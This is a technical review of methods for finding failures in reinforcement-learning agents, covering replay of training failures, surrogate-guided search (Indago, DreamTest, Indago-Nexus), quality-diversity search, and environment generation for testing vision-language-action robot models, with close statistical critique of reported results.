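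Indago also found varied failures without failure seeds. In parking, hill climbing with saliency and random seeds reached 90% input coverage, compared with 50% for sampling. On the humanoid, hill climbing with saliency had higher output entropy with random seeds (78%) than with failure seeds (54%), although the difference was not significant. These results fit the local-search explanation better than the changing-agent one.

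All 13 diversity wins came from pairings in which failure seeds also found significantly more failures, so some of the extra variety may come from the larger number of failures. In driving, for example, hill climbing with saliency found 11 failures from failure seeds and two from random ones. But the larger number can't explain all of the extra variety. Without saliency, hill climbing found four driving failures from failure seeds and three from random seeds, yet input entropy was 74% with failure seeds and 24% with random ones.

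The driving results may have another weakness, because a seeded search can return its own seed. Xu and colleagues noticed that many driving seeds lie close to the limits of the track rules, so hill climbing often has difficulty building a valid neighbouring track. When DreamTest's ensemble guided their genetic search, an average of 33.0 of the 36.8 driving failures were exact copies of failures in the log. Genetic search with a single Indago-style classifier found only 0.4 novel failures per 50 driving tests, while hill climbing found 5.7.

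Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure, whether or not it was already in the log. Genetic search accounts for only two of the ten driving wins on diversity, and hill climbing for the other eight, so copying probably does not explain most of them. However, Xu and colleagues used a driving log of a different size, so the amount of copying in the original experiment may have been different.

Even without these problems, the experiment could not isolate the effect of a changing agent. Failure seeds differ from random seeds both because the agent has failed on them and because it was changing while those failures accumulated. Known failures might make good seeds even if they all came from a single version of the agent.

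A tester could separate the effect of a changing agent from the effect of using known failures by collecting 200 failures from one checkpoint and another 200 from checkpoints spread across training. The two sets should contain similar numbers of configurations that the final agent still fails, and the tester should compare variety at equal numbers of confirmed failures. Biagiola and Tonella did not run this comparison, so their explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

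### Replaying the recorded failures

If training failures are varied and still relevant, a tester may not need a search. Biagiola and Tonella replayed the recorded failures on the final agents, leaving out the first 30% of each log, and compared the results with Indago's.

| Average number of failures | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
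| Hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |

In parking, replay found significantly more failures than either hill climbing or genetic search. Its failures were about as varied as those from hill climbing and more varied than those from genetic search. On the humanoid, replay found almost nothing, and both searches did better on every measure. In driving, replay and hill climbing were about equal. Genetic search found three times as many failures as replay, but their output entropy was only 7%, compared with 76% for replay. Biagiola and Tonella do not state how many recorded failures each replay ran, so these counts cannot be used to calculate a survival rate or to compare the methods on a known equal budget.

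Replaying the training failures is a more direct check on their variety because no search alters them. In parking, the replayed failures covered both input clusters, but genetic search, which started from failures in the same log, ended up in only one. The search therefore lost variety that the training failures had. This doesn't show that the changing agent caused the variety, because the simulator generates layouts at random and would produce varied ones even for an agent that never changed.

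### Do replay and search find different failures?

Two methods can be equally varied and still find the same kinds of failure. Biagiola and Tonella therefore pooled the replayed failures with Indago's, sorted them into clusters and calculated the *Gini purity* of each cluster. If a share p of the failures in a cluster comes from replay, the purity is p² + (1 − p)². A cluster with nine failures from replay and one from Indago has a purity of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, while an even mixture has a purity of 0.5.

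Average purity was 68% for hill climbing and 81% for genetic search. Biagiola and Tonella conclude that replayed and new failures are highly complementary because purity was always above 50%, but purity cannot fall below 50% when there are two methods. Purity also rises when one method contributes more failures than the other, even if both spread them over the clusters in the same way. The last column below shows the purity that the average failure counts would give if both methods did spread them in the same way.

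| Replay compared with | Input purity | Output purity | Purity with no separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill climbing, parking | 60% | 67% | 58% |
| Hill climbing, driving | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| Genetic search, parking | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Genetic search, driving | 73% | 70% | 64% |

Hill climbing's driving failures are almost completely mixed with the replayed ones, and its parking failures are only slightly separated, possibly because hill climbing does not move far from its seeds. Purity on the humanoid was between 83% and 90%, but each comparison involved only four or five failures, so many clusters would contain a single failure and be pure automatically.

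Outside the humanoid, the only strong difference is between replay and genetic search in parking. All the failures that genetic search found were in one input cluster. Replay also found failures there, and only replay reached the other cluster. On the humanoid, however, replay covered about a third of the input clusters, while the two searches covered more than 90%.

Biagiola and Tonella advise developers to use both replay and search. The coverage results support this advice better than the purity figures do, because replay did well in parking but badly on the humanoid, and a developer cannot know in advance which result to expect.

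### When the recorded failures no longer work

Biagiola and Tonella also tested Indago on agents whose training failures had little value as tests. They trained new agents on easier versions of the tasks: parking with no other cars, controlling a humanoid with less variation in its starting posture, and driving on gentler tracks. After they discarded the first 30% of each log, only 17 parking failures and 13 driving failures remained. The humanoid log still had 318 failures because the agent's performance dropped partway through training.

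Replaying these failures produced an average of one failure in parking, one on the humanoid and two in driving. Random testing produced one in parking, one on the humanoid and none in driving. Indago, using hill climbing with saliency and random seeds, found three in each task.

With so few failures to learn from, Biagiola and Tonella also tried a *regressor*, a surrogate that predicts how close the agent comes to failing. They measured closeness by how near the humanoid's height came to the limits that define a fall, and by how far the car strayed from the centre of the road in driving. This let episodes that the agent only just passed help guide the search. With the regressor, Indago found 3 failures in parking, 12 on the humanoid and 10 in driving, covering 80%, 100% and 100% of the output clusters respectively.

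Indago produced these varied failures without using any recorded failures as seeds. Its regressor had still learned from a changing agent's log, so the experiment doesn't rule out that this history helped, but it could have done so only through the regressor's predictions.

The regressor found no more parking failures than the classifier did. For parking, its measure of closeness to failure was episode length, and Biagiola and Tonella point out that a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its spot.

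## How many training-time failures survive to the final agent

Biagiola and Tonella counted how many replayed failures still made the final agent fail, but not how many were replayed. Xu and colleagues report both numbers. While evaluating DreamTest, their surrogate for the same three tasks, they ran the final agent once on each configuration they took from the training logs, so each of these configurations has one result from training and one from the final agent.

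### What changed on the second run

In parking, the final agent repeated 4,547 configurations logged during training, and 91 results changed: 71 from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

A failure rate of 2.6% means about 118 recorded failures. The final agent passed 71 of these, so about 60% were stale and 47 remained. It also failed 20 new configurations, for a total of about 67 failures. About 138 configurations (118 + 20) failed at least once, so the overlap between the recorded and final failures is 47/138, or about 0.34. The table repeats the calculation for the other two tasks. Values marked ≈ come from rounded failure rates.

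| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configurations re-run | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Fail in training, pass with final agent | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Pass in training, fail with final agent | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate in training | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate of final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Recorded failures | ≈118 | ≈746 | ≈594 |
| Share of recorded failures that are stale | ≈60% | ≈59% | ≈38% |
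| Overlap of old and new failures | ≈0.34 | ≈0.27 | ≈0.41 |
| Share of final agent's failures already recorded | ≈70% | ≈43% | ≈56% |

The final agent still failed most of the configurations recorded as failures during training in driving, but not in parking or on the humanoid. Even in parking, a recorded failure is a far better test than a recorded pass. The final agent failed about 40% of the configurations that had failed in training and 0.45% of those that had passed, a ratio of almost 90. The ratio is about ten on the humanoid and in driving.

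On the humanoid (last row), more than half of the configurations that the final agent failed had passed in training, so a tester who relied on replaying the recorded failures would miss them.

The overlap in parking is low partly because the final agent fails less often. Even if all 67 of its failures had been among the 118 recorded ones, the overlap would have been only 0.57. On the humanoid, the two sets are almost the same size, so the overlap is low because the failures occurred on different configurations.

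### Learning or chance?

Each result comes from a single run in a simulator that is not perfectly repeatable, so we can't conclude that the humanoid learned to handle 439 starting postures and forgot how to handle 406.

The humanoid results can be explained without any learning. In a simple model, the policy never changes, has a 42% chance of falling from each of 1,734 postures, and never falls from the rest. If a tester runs this policy twice from all 10,658 postures, it will fall both times from about 307 of them, only the first time from about 422, and only the second time from another 422. The actual counts were about 307, 439 and 406. The 42% and the 1,734 come from fitting the model to the data, so the close match does not show that the model is right. In the model, 58% of the failures recorded in the first run look stale because they don't recur in the second, and the overlap between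 the two sets of failures is 0.27, even though the policy is the same in both runs.

The near-equal counts make this explanation hard to dismiss. Chance would produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, whereas an improving agent should turn more failures into passes than passes into failures. If each of the 845 humanoid changes were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 29. The observed difference is 33, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

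The other two tasks are less balanced. In parking, the difference of 51 is more than five standard deviations, so this kind of chance cannot explain it. In driving, the difference is 64, or 2.8 standard deviations, but here the final agent did worse on these tracks than its earlier versions.

Simulator noise also matters least in parking, since Biagiola and Tonella needed repeated runs only for the other two tasks. The parking changes must therefore come mostly from changes in the policy or from exploratory actions during training. Exploration could easily have caused some of the 71 stale failures. It is less likely to explain the 20 new failures, because a random action would have had to make the earlier version succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Those 20 are therefore the most likely to show abilities that the agent really lost.

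Agents can lose abilities as they train. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained networks on box-pushing puzzles with more and more boxes, and their success rate on puzzles with few boxes gradually fell. The humanoid may have forgotten some postures in the same way while gaining about as many new successes, but chance could also explain the counts.

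Studies of other driving simulators give only a rough idea of how much noise to expect. A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the scenarios they ran in the CARLA driving simulator were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). In Xu and colleagues' driving task, 10% of results changed. But a flaky test can give the same result twice. If it fails in a tenth of runs, two runs will differ only 18% of the time.

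The causes are hard to remove. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists concurrency (several processes running at once) among them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the causes as generally unknown and difficult to control.

Whether a failure counts as surviving depends on how repeated runs are scored. Biagiola and Tonella count a failure only if the agent falls in more than half of ten runs, so a posture with a 42% chance of a fall would count only about 20% of the time. This may partly explain why their replay found about one humanoid failure, while about 41% of the recorded failures survived in Xu and colleagues' data. The two experiments also used different training logs.

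Running the final agent a second time on the same configurations would be a useful control. If about 8% of its humanoid results changed again, little of the original change could be attributed to learning. To find out whether the agent had learned to handle a particular posture, a tester would need to run both the final agent and the checkpoint that originally fell from that posture several times. Without those runs, it is best to treat a new failure as a signal to inspect rather than proof of a fault, as *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) does in its comparison of model revisions.

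### Which episodes the logs contain

The share of stale failures also depends on which part of training the log covers, because a log that includes the first episodes will contain many failures that soon go stale. Xu and colleagues do not state whether their logs include those episodes. Their logs hold 5,099 episodes for parking, 12,000 for humanoid and 5,779 for driving. Biagiola and Tonella list 8,789, 6,965 and 11,274 respectively for their main experiment, so the two sets of logs differ.

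Xu and colleagues' humanoid log contains 836 falls, or 7% of episodes, and this low rate suggests that the earliest episodes are missing. Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid fell much more often early in training. They trained it for 1.5 million time steps, and a successful episode lasts 300. After they dropped the first 30% of the log, about 4,600 successful episodes remained, which account for 1.38 million steps. The 2,090 dropped episodes therefore averaged at most about 57 steps, so at least 80% of them must have ended in a fall. The full log would contain almost 2,000 falls, or 28% of all episodes. Unless Xu and colleagues' agent learned much faster, their log probably begins after the agent had learned to stay upright. In that case, more than 59% of the failures over the whole of training would be stale.

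The final agent failed 12.8% of the tracks in the driving log, or about six in every 50. Random testing found fewer than one new failure per 50 newly generated tracks. The logged tracks therefore seem to be much harder than those generated for random testing, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why. The 62% survival rate in driving may not apply to a log of ordinary tracks.

The choice of configurations to re-run is less of a concern, because they should be representative of the rest. Xu and colleagues split each log at random ten times, each time holding out 20% for testing, and re-ran the held-out configurations. A configuration has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of landing in at least one of the ten test sets, which matches the share of each log they re-ran (about 89%).

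### A better agent leaves fewer usable failures

Survival rates near 40% come from agents that still fail fairly often. When Uesato and colleagues replayed recorded falls on far more reliable humanoids, the median agent fell about once in 10,000 replays, a survival rate of roughly 0.01%.

The two humanoid results are similar in relative terms. Uesato and colleagues' median agent fell once in about 110,000 random episodes, so a recorded failure was about 11 times as likely to cause a fall as a random start. In Xu and colleagues' data, a recorded humanoid failure was about six times as likely to cause a fall as the average logged posture. The survival rates differ by a factor of about 4,000, mostly because Xu and colleagues' agent falls far more often. A developer with a very reliable agent should therefore expect replay to need many runs, even if the recorded failures identify the right kind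 of configuration.

### How DreamTest imagines an episode

DreamTest uses a *world model* where Indago uses a classifier. The world model predicts how a simulation will continue from its current state and the agent's next action. It learns from the steps in the log, each of which records what the agent observed, what it did, what reward it received and whether the episode ended.

To score a new configuration, DreamTest plays out an imagined episode:

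1. A network converts the configuration into an internal state. Part of this state is random, so one configuration can lead to several different episodes.
2. The model predicts the agent's next action from that state.
3. It updates the state using the predicted action and the configuration. Supplying the configuration at every step keeps a bend in the road, for example, available to the model as the imagined car approaches it.
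4. It predicts the next observation and reward, the probability that the episode ends at this point, and the probability that this ending is a failure.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches the time limit.

During training, the model can compare its predictions with a recorded episode at every step, but when it scores a new configuration, it has only its own predictions to build on, so errors can accumulate. Xu and colleagues therefore also train it to predict its internal state several steps ahead without the observations in between.

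The final score weights each failure prediction by the chance that the episode ends at that step. Let dₜ be the predicted probability that the episode ends at step t if it has lasted that long, and let yₜ be the predicted probability of failure. The weight of step t is

wₜ = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₜ₋₁) · dₜ,

and the score is Σ wₜyₜ, averaged over several imagined episodes. Any probability left over at the end goes to the last step.

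Suppose an imagined parking attempt lasts three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The first two weights are 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The third step gets the remaining 0.45. The score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.695.

The weights matter because the model learns to predict failure only from the last step of each recorded episode. Its failure prediction for a car still halfway to its parking spot is therefore unreliable, but it gets little weight because the episode is unlikely to end there.

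Xu and colleagues evaluated the scores by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the model predicts. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the failure rate. In driving, DreamTest scored 0.393. Replacing the weighted score with a plain average over the steps reduced this to 0.155, and predicting directly from the model's representation of the configuration, with no imagined episode, gave 0.177. On the humanoid, imagining the episode made almost no difference (0.210 against 0.205), probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the robot can keep its balance.

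### Learning from stale results

DreamTest learns from a log that mixes different versions of the agent. Unlike Uesato and colleagues' predictor, it has no input for the stage of training. Its imagined agent copies the logged actions, so it blends all the logged versions and their exploratory behaviour. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy instead in future work.

Even so, the stale results made the rankings only slightly worse. Xu and colleagues scored the same predictions twice, once against the logged outcomes and once against the final agent's. The table shows each score divided by the failure rate, which is roughly the score a random ranking would get.

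| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on logged outcomes | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Score on final agent's outcomes | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Logged outcomes: multiple of random ranking | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Final agent: multiple of random ranking | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

In parking, the raw score is lower for the final agent because failures are rarer, but the advantage over random ranking is larger. About 60% of the recorded parking failures were stale, but a model trained on such failures ranked the final agent's failures well above chance. This ranking result is better evidence for the value of training history than the survival rate, because the model can learn which configurations are difficult even from stale failures.

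### New failures and copies of old ones

Xu and colleagues then used the surrogates to generate 50 tests per method. They combined ten separately trained models of each type and tried up to three searches. *Ranking* scores 3,000 new configurations and picks the highest-scoring ones. The other two, a genetic search and hill climbing, start from recorded failures. The table gives the results of the best combination for DreamTest and for the other surrogates, averaged over ten runs.

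| Novel failures per 50 tests | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamTest | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 21.5 (ranking) | 12.2 (ranking) |
| Best other surrogate | 11.2 (genetic search) | 17.6 (hill climbing) | 6.8 (ranking) |
| DreamTest's advantage | 29% | 22% | 79% |
| p-value | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The advantage is statistically significant in parking and driving but not on the humanoid. Some of it comes from combining ten models. A single DreamTest model found 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7 novel failures with its best search, while the best results for any other single surrogate were 5.4, 11.7 and 6.3.

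The humanoid and driving results are more convincing evidence of new failures than the parking results, because they come from ranking, which draws fresh configurations. In parking, hill climbing starts from recorded failures, and a tiny change is enough to make one count as novel. With ranking, DreamTest found 6.6 novel parking failures, less than half as many as with hill climbing. Hill climbing may find more because it searches better, because it stays close to known failures, or both.

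A raw count of failures can be misleading. In driving, DreamTest's genetic search found 36.8 failures, but only 3.8 were novel. The other 33.0 were exact copies. These are still real failures of the final agent, and a developer who only wants failing tests could use them, but replay could have found them without a surrogate or a search.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was too accurate for this search. It may have identified the dangerous area around a recorded track so precisely that the search never left it, while the noisier scores of weaker surrogates let the search move elsewhere. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

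### Are the new failures varied?

To compare variety, Xu and colleagues clustered the agent's behaviour during novel failures. They used the car's position for the parking task, the height of the torso for the humanoid, and the car's distance from the centre of the road for the driving task. They set the total number of clusters to each value from 2 to 40 and counted how many each method reached.

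In parking and on the humanoid task, DreamTest with ranking reached the most clusters at almost every setting. In driving, the results depended more on the search method. The genetic search averaged 3.8 novel failures across 1.1 clusters, while ranking averaged 12.2 across 4.8. With hill climbing, DreamTest and the Indago-style classifier reached similar numbers of clusters in both driving and the humanoid task.

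Varying the number of clusters does not correct for the number of failures. With 40 equally likely clusters, 12 random failures would cover 10.5 clusters on average and 7 would cover 6.5. A method that finds more failures therefore tends to lead when there are many clusters, even if its failures are no more varied. In driving, DreamTest with ranking led only at the larger cluster counts, so its advantage there may come mainly from finding more failures. Comparing methods at equal numbers of novel failures would show whether it does.

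### No direct comparison of checkpoints

No published study appears to have generated tests separately at several checkpoints of one agent and compared the failure sets. Xu and colleagues come closest, but they compare the final agent with a mixture of earlier versions that each attempted different configurations. Their overlap of 0.34 in parking is therefore not between two checkpoints, and it cannot show whether failure sets change gradually or suddenly.

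Some studies track failures during training without checking whether the same ones persist. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* plots how the number of bugs falls as training continues. A fall from 20 bugs to 10 could mean that half the original bugs remain, or that all 20 have gone and 10 new ones have appeared.

*RTPO* (2026) reports the types of failure at five points in the training of a language-model agent on airline customer-service tasks. At step 10, 37.5% of attempts never reached a proper end, and by step 50 none had this problem. Over the same period, the share that ended normally but failed the task rose from 47% to 59%. This was the most common type of failure at both steps. The figures come from ordinary training attempts and do not show whether the agent failed the same tasks at both steps. They also appear to rest on only 32 attempts per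 step, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/32.

Comparisons between separately trained agents give some idea of how much their failures can differ. Betten and colleagues generated tests that one policy failed and ran them on 20 others of similar strength, in simplified versions of four Atari games. A policy failed a test if the game ended within ten steps. On average, the other policies failed about 24% of the tests in Breakout, 42% in Asterix, 50% in Seaquest and 88% in Space Invaders. The tests were deterministic, so the disagreements reflect real differences between the policies. The Space Invaders figure may be too high, because only 38% of those tests had a confirmed solution and the rest may be impossible for any policy to pass.

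Lin and colleagues found that some failures form solid blocks in the space of configurations while others are isolated points. If successive checkpoints show the same two patterns, a failure inside a large block may be more likely to survive further training than an isolated one, but nobody has tested this on checkpoints.

Such a study is practical. A tester could generate tests against each of five checkpoints of a humanoid agent, pool 1,500 of them, and run every checkpoint ten times on each test. Comparing two halves of a checkpoint's runs would show how much its failure set varies by chance, and any difference between checkpoints beyond that would be due to training. This would take 75,000 simulator runs, fewer than the 210,000 Biagiola and Tonella used for their main comparison of testing methods.

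## Searching a finished agent for varied failures

A tester who wants varied failures can make variety an explicit goal of the search. Such a search needs only one fixed policy, so if it works well, variety alone is a weak reason to test an agent during training. The methods differ mainly in their definition of variety.

### Adding distance as a second objective

Indago's genetic search kept returning similar parking layouts because predicted risk was its only objective. Indago-Nexus, the tool presented in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, scores each candidate configuration on both the failure probability that Indago's surrogate predicts and the candidate's distance from an archive of tests chosen by earlier searches. Each search adds one configuration to the archive, so later candidates get a lower distance score if they resemble those already chosen. The agent runs only the archived configurations.

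Indago-Nexus can measure distance in two ways. The Euclidean version averages the candidate's distances from all archived tests. The other version uses principal component analysis (PCA) to compress each configuration to a few numbers that keep most of the differences between configurations, then measures the candidate's distance to the centre of the nearest cluster.

Average distance to the archive can give a copy of an archived layout the same score as a new layout. If the archive holds two layouts that differ only in the car's heading, at 0 and 10 degrees, a new layout at 5 degrees is 5 from each, so its average is 5. A copy of the first layout is 0 from one and 10 from the other, so its average is also 5. If each archived layout is its own cluster, the nearest-centre measure gives the new layout 5 and the copy 0.

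The riskiest candidate is rarely also the most distant one. Take four candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted risk | Distance from archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 8 |
| C | 0.30 | 9 |
| D | 0.80 | 5 |

B beats D on both scores, so D drops out. None of A, B and C beats another on both, so together they form the *Pareto front*, the set of best trade-offs. Indago-Nexus then picks either the candidate with the highest risk, which is A, or the *knee point*, beyond which a small gain on one score means a large loss on the other. The knee point here is B, because moving to A would add 0.10 to the risk but lose 7 units of distance, and moving to C would add one unit of distance but lose 0.55 of risk.

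### More kinds of failure from fewer failures

*The Pursuit of Diversity* tested two evolutionary algorithms, NSGA-II and AGE-MOEA, with both distance measures and both ways of picking from the front. It ran each of the eight combinations 50 times on Indago's three tasks. It clustered the agent's behaviour during failures and counted each cluster as one *unique failure*. The table gives medians for Indago's genetic search and for Indago-Nexus with AGE-MOEA, Euclidean distance and the knee point.

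| | Unique failures | Input entropy | Output entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking: Indago | 5 | 0% | 49% |
| Parking: Indago-Nexus | 7 | 64% | 62% |
| Humanoid: Indago | 1 | 29% | 0% |
| Humanoid: Indago-Nexus | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Driving: Indago | 3 | 62% | 34% |
| Driving: Indago-Nexus | 5.5 | 57% | 72% |

Indago-Nexus found 40% more unique failures in parking and 83% more in driving. The parking result is more informative because a larger number of failures cannot explain it. Indago-Nexus found fewer failures there in total (10 against 14.5), but they fell into more clusters.

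In driving, the median number of unique failures rose from 3 with Indago to 5.5 with Indago-Nexus, but the middle half of Indago-Nexus's runs spanned a range of six, so a single run could do much better or worse. The car's behaviour was more varied than with Indago, but the tracks were not, even though the search rewarded varied tracks. On the humanoid, Indago-Nexus found a median of one failure, too few for any variety.

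The baseline was also easy to beat on variety. *The Pursuit of Diversity* used Indago's genetic search as the baseline because it had found the most failures in the original experiments, but Biagiola and Tonella had recommended hill climbing, whose failures were more varied. The paper did not test hill climbing, so its results do not show whether a second objective gives more variety than many separate local searches.

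A comparison within Indago-Nexus shows more clearly what the second objective contributes. With AGE-MOEA and Euclidean distance in parking, picking the candidate with the highest predicted risk gave 7 failures of 4 kinds and an input entropy of 12%. Picking the knee point gave 10 failures of 7 kinds and an entropy of 64%. The highest-risk candidates may have led to fewer failures because some of them came from an area where the surrogate overestimates the risk.

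*The Pursuit of Diversity* concludes that the knee point gives consistently better results, but its numbers for driving do not support this. With NSGA-II, picking the riskiest track gave 34 or 50 failures, depending on the distance measure, while picking the knee point gave 30 with either measure. The riskiest tracks also produced more unique failures (6 against 5) and had higher input entropy. Many of these failures may be copies of recorded ones, as were most of the failures that Xu and colleagues found with a seeded genetic search in driving.

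The reported savings in time are harder to interpret. Indago-Nexus reached its first failure 18% sooner than Indago in parking, 36% sooner on the humanoid and 67% sooner in driving. But Indago's median time was 150.5 in both parking and humanoid, even though it found about seven times as many failures in parking. The middle half of its runs differed by no more than 0.03. Times would vary far more if they depended on when a failure was found, so a fixed search time probably determined the 150.5 median. Some of the driving experiments also ran on a different machine, where they were considerably faster.

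Indago-Nexus still depends on the training history, because it uses the same surrogate as Indago and also starts from recorded failures.

### Replacing the surrogate

Students at Delft University of Technology kept Indago's general approach but changed the model that predicts failures. Three bachelor's theses, all titled *Surrogate Reloaded*, each tried a different neural network: Montero González (2025) used a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, Braszczyński (2025) used a convolutional network, and van den Wildenberg (2025) used an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. Ramai (2025), in *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used an ensemble of decision trees. Annibale Panichella and Antony Bartlett, who wrote *The Pursuit of Diversity* with a third author, supervised all four theses.

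A convolutional network may suit parking because the problem is spatial. Indago's classifier receives the twenty parking spots as separate inputs and has to learn from examples which spots are neighbours. A convolutional network can detect a local pattern, such as two parked cars on either side of an empty spot, anywhere in the row.

Braszczyński found that the surrogate with the best validation scores was not the best at finding failures. A network with a small gap between its training and validation losses reached a failure rate of 0.62, while one with a large gap, a sign of overfitting, reached 0.43. This matters for Indago-Nexus because its search moves towards tests that the surrogate scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. With a better surrogate, more of the proposed tests would expose failures, but those failures would not necessarily be more varied.

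### Keeping the best test in every cell

*Quality-diversity search* divides an agent's possible behaviours into a grid and tries to fill each cell with the best test that produces that behaviour. It doesn't need a surrogate or a training log, so a tester can use it on an agent whose training nobody recorded. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* applied it to fixed policies, including two that anyone can download already trained.

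In Lunar Lander, one of its tasks, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad, and each test sets the force that pushes the craft at the start. The grid's two axes are the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. Each axis has 50 intervals, so the grid has 2,500 cells.

An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the grid as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random tests and put each in the cell for the behaviour it caused.
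2. Take tests from the grid and alter them slightly.
3. Run the agent on the altered tests, recording its behaviour and total reward.
4. Place each test in its cell if the cell is empty or if the agent earned less reward than on the test already there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of 5,000 runs is used up.

The algorithm compares rewards because a pass or fail result doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. It keeps only one of a hundred fast landings at the same spot, since they all belong to one cell, while a slow landing elsewhere gets a separate cell even if it went fairly well. At the end, the tester keeps only the tests that the agent failed.

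The experiments also included Novelty Search, which ignores the reward and looks only for new behaviour, and MDPFuzz, a tool that alters starting situations and keeps those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Besides Lunar Lander, the tasks were Bipedal Walker, in which a two-legged robot crosses a course of 15 obstacles, and Taxi, in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger on a grid. All simulations were deterministic. The table compares each method with random testing on the same budget, using medians over ten repetitions.

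| Change relative to random testing | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures, MAP-Elites | +206% | +30% | +12% |
| Failures, Novelty Search | +152% | +56% | −23% |
| Failures, MDPFuzz | about the same | +17% | −27% |
| Cells with a failure, MAP-Elites | +189% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Cells with a failure, Novelty Search | +138% | no significant change | no significant change |

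MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing in every task, but it found more kinds of failure only in Lunar Lander. In Bipedal Walker, its failures fell into about as many cells as those from random testing. The evidence that quality-diversity search finds more varied failures comes from only one of the three tasks, and the grid used to judge the methods is the same one that MAP-Elites is designed to fill.

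### Variety depends on the description

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* also measured how far apart the simulations ended. By this measure, the Lunar Lander failures from the two quality-diversity methods were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing. The paper suggests that the craft first touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape as it moved towards the pad. The grid records only the first contact with the ground, so these failures filled many cells and were counted as different.

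A developer would learn something from such a collection about which approaches go wrong, but many of the failures would be near-duplicates in what the craft crashes into.

In Bipedal Walker, the experiment repeated the search with four pairs of behaviour measures, built from quantities such as the distance covered, the angle of the body and the force at the joints. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more. Novelty Search looks only for new behaviour, so poorly chosen measures give it little useful guidance, whereas MAP-Elites can still use the reward. MAP-Elites is therefore safer for a tester who has no well-tried measures for the task.

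### Measuring variety inside the policy

Choosing behaviour measures by hand is harder for a robot that follows written instructions in many different scenes. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) take these measures from the policy itself. They test *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. These models learned mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the method only needs to run them and read their internal activations.

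Their method, Q-DEG, records the activations in the last layer before the model produces its first action. Zhao and colleagues call these activations the model's "first impression" of the environment. PCA reduces them from 1,024–4,096 dimensions to two, which form the axes of a 100-by-100 grid. Two environments count as similar if the model represents their opening scenes similarly, even if a person would describe them differently.

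Each environment has 25 settings, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colour of the table. Changing them at random can produce a scene that doesn't match the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl and plate must stay close together. Q-DEG therefore repairs invalid environments with the smallest change that makes them valid again, and penalises the search in proportion to the size of that change.

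The model attempts each environment four times. If it fails all four attempts, Q-DEG sets the failure score to zero to ensure that every environment it counts as a failure is solvable. This rule also excludes some of the most dangerous environments. An environment in which the model fails 90% of the time has a 66% chance of four failures in a row. One in which it fails only 5% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one failure and can enter the collection.

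To spread the search over the grid, Q-DEG gives each cell a threshold that starts at zero. A new environment's value is its failure score minus its cell's threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards it. For example, if environments with a score of 0.75 land one after another in an empty cell, the first has a value of 0.75, the second 0.675, the third about 0.61 and the eleventh about 0.26. The search uses these values to decide where to sample next.

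Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two other methods on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks and three models. The first method drew random environments close to the default settings, and the second used the same search algorithm as Q-DEG but rewarded only failure. Each method had 3,200 runs, enough for 800 environments. At least 92% of the 10,000 cells must therefore have stayed empty, so Q-DEG covered only a small part of the space of activations.

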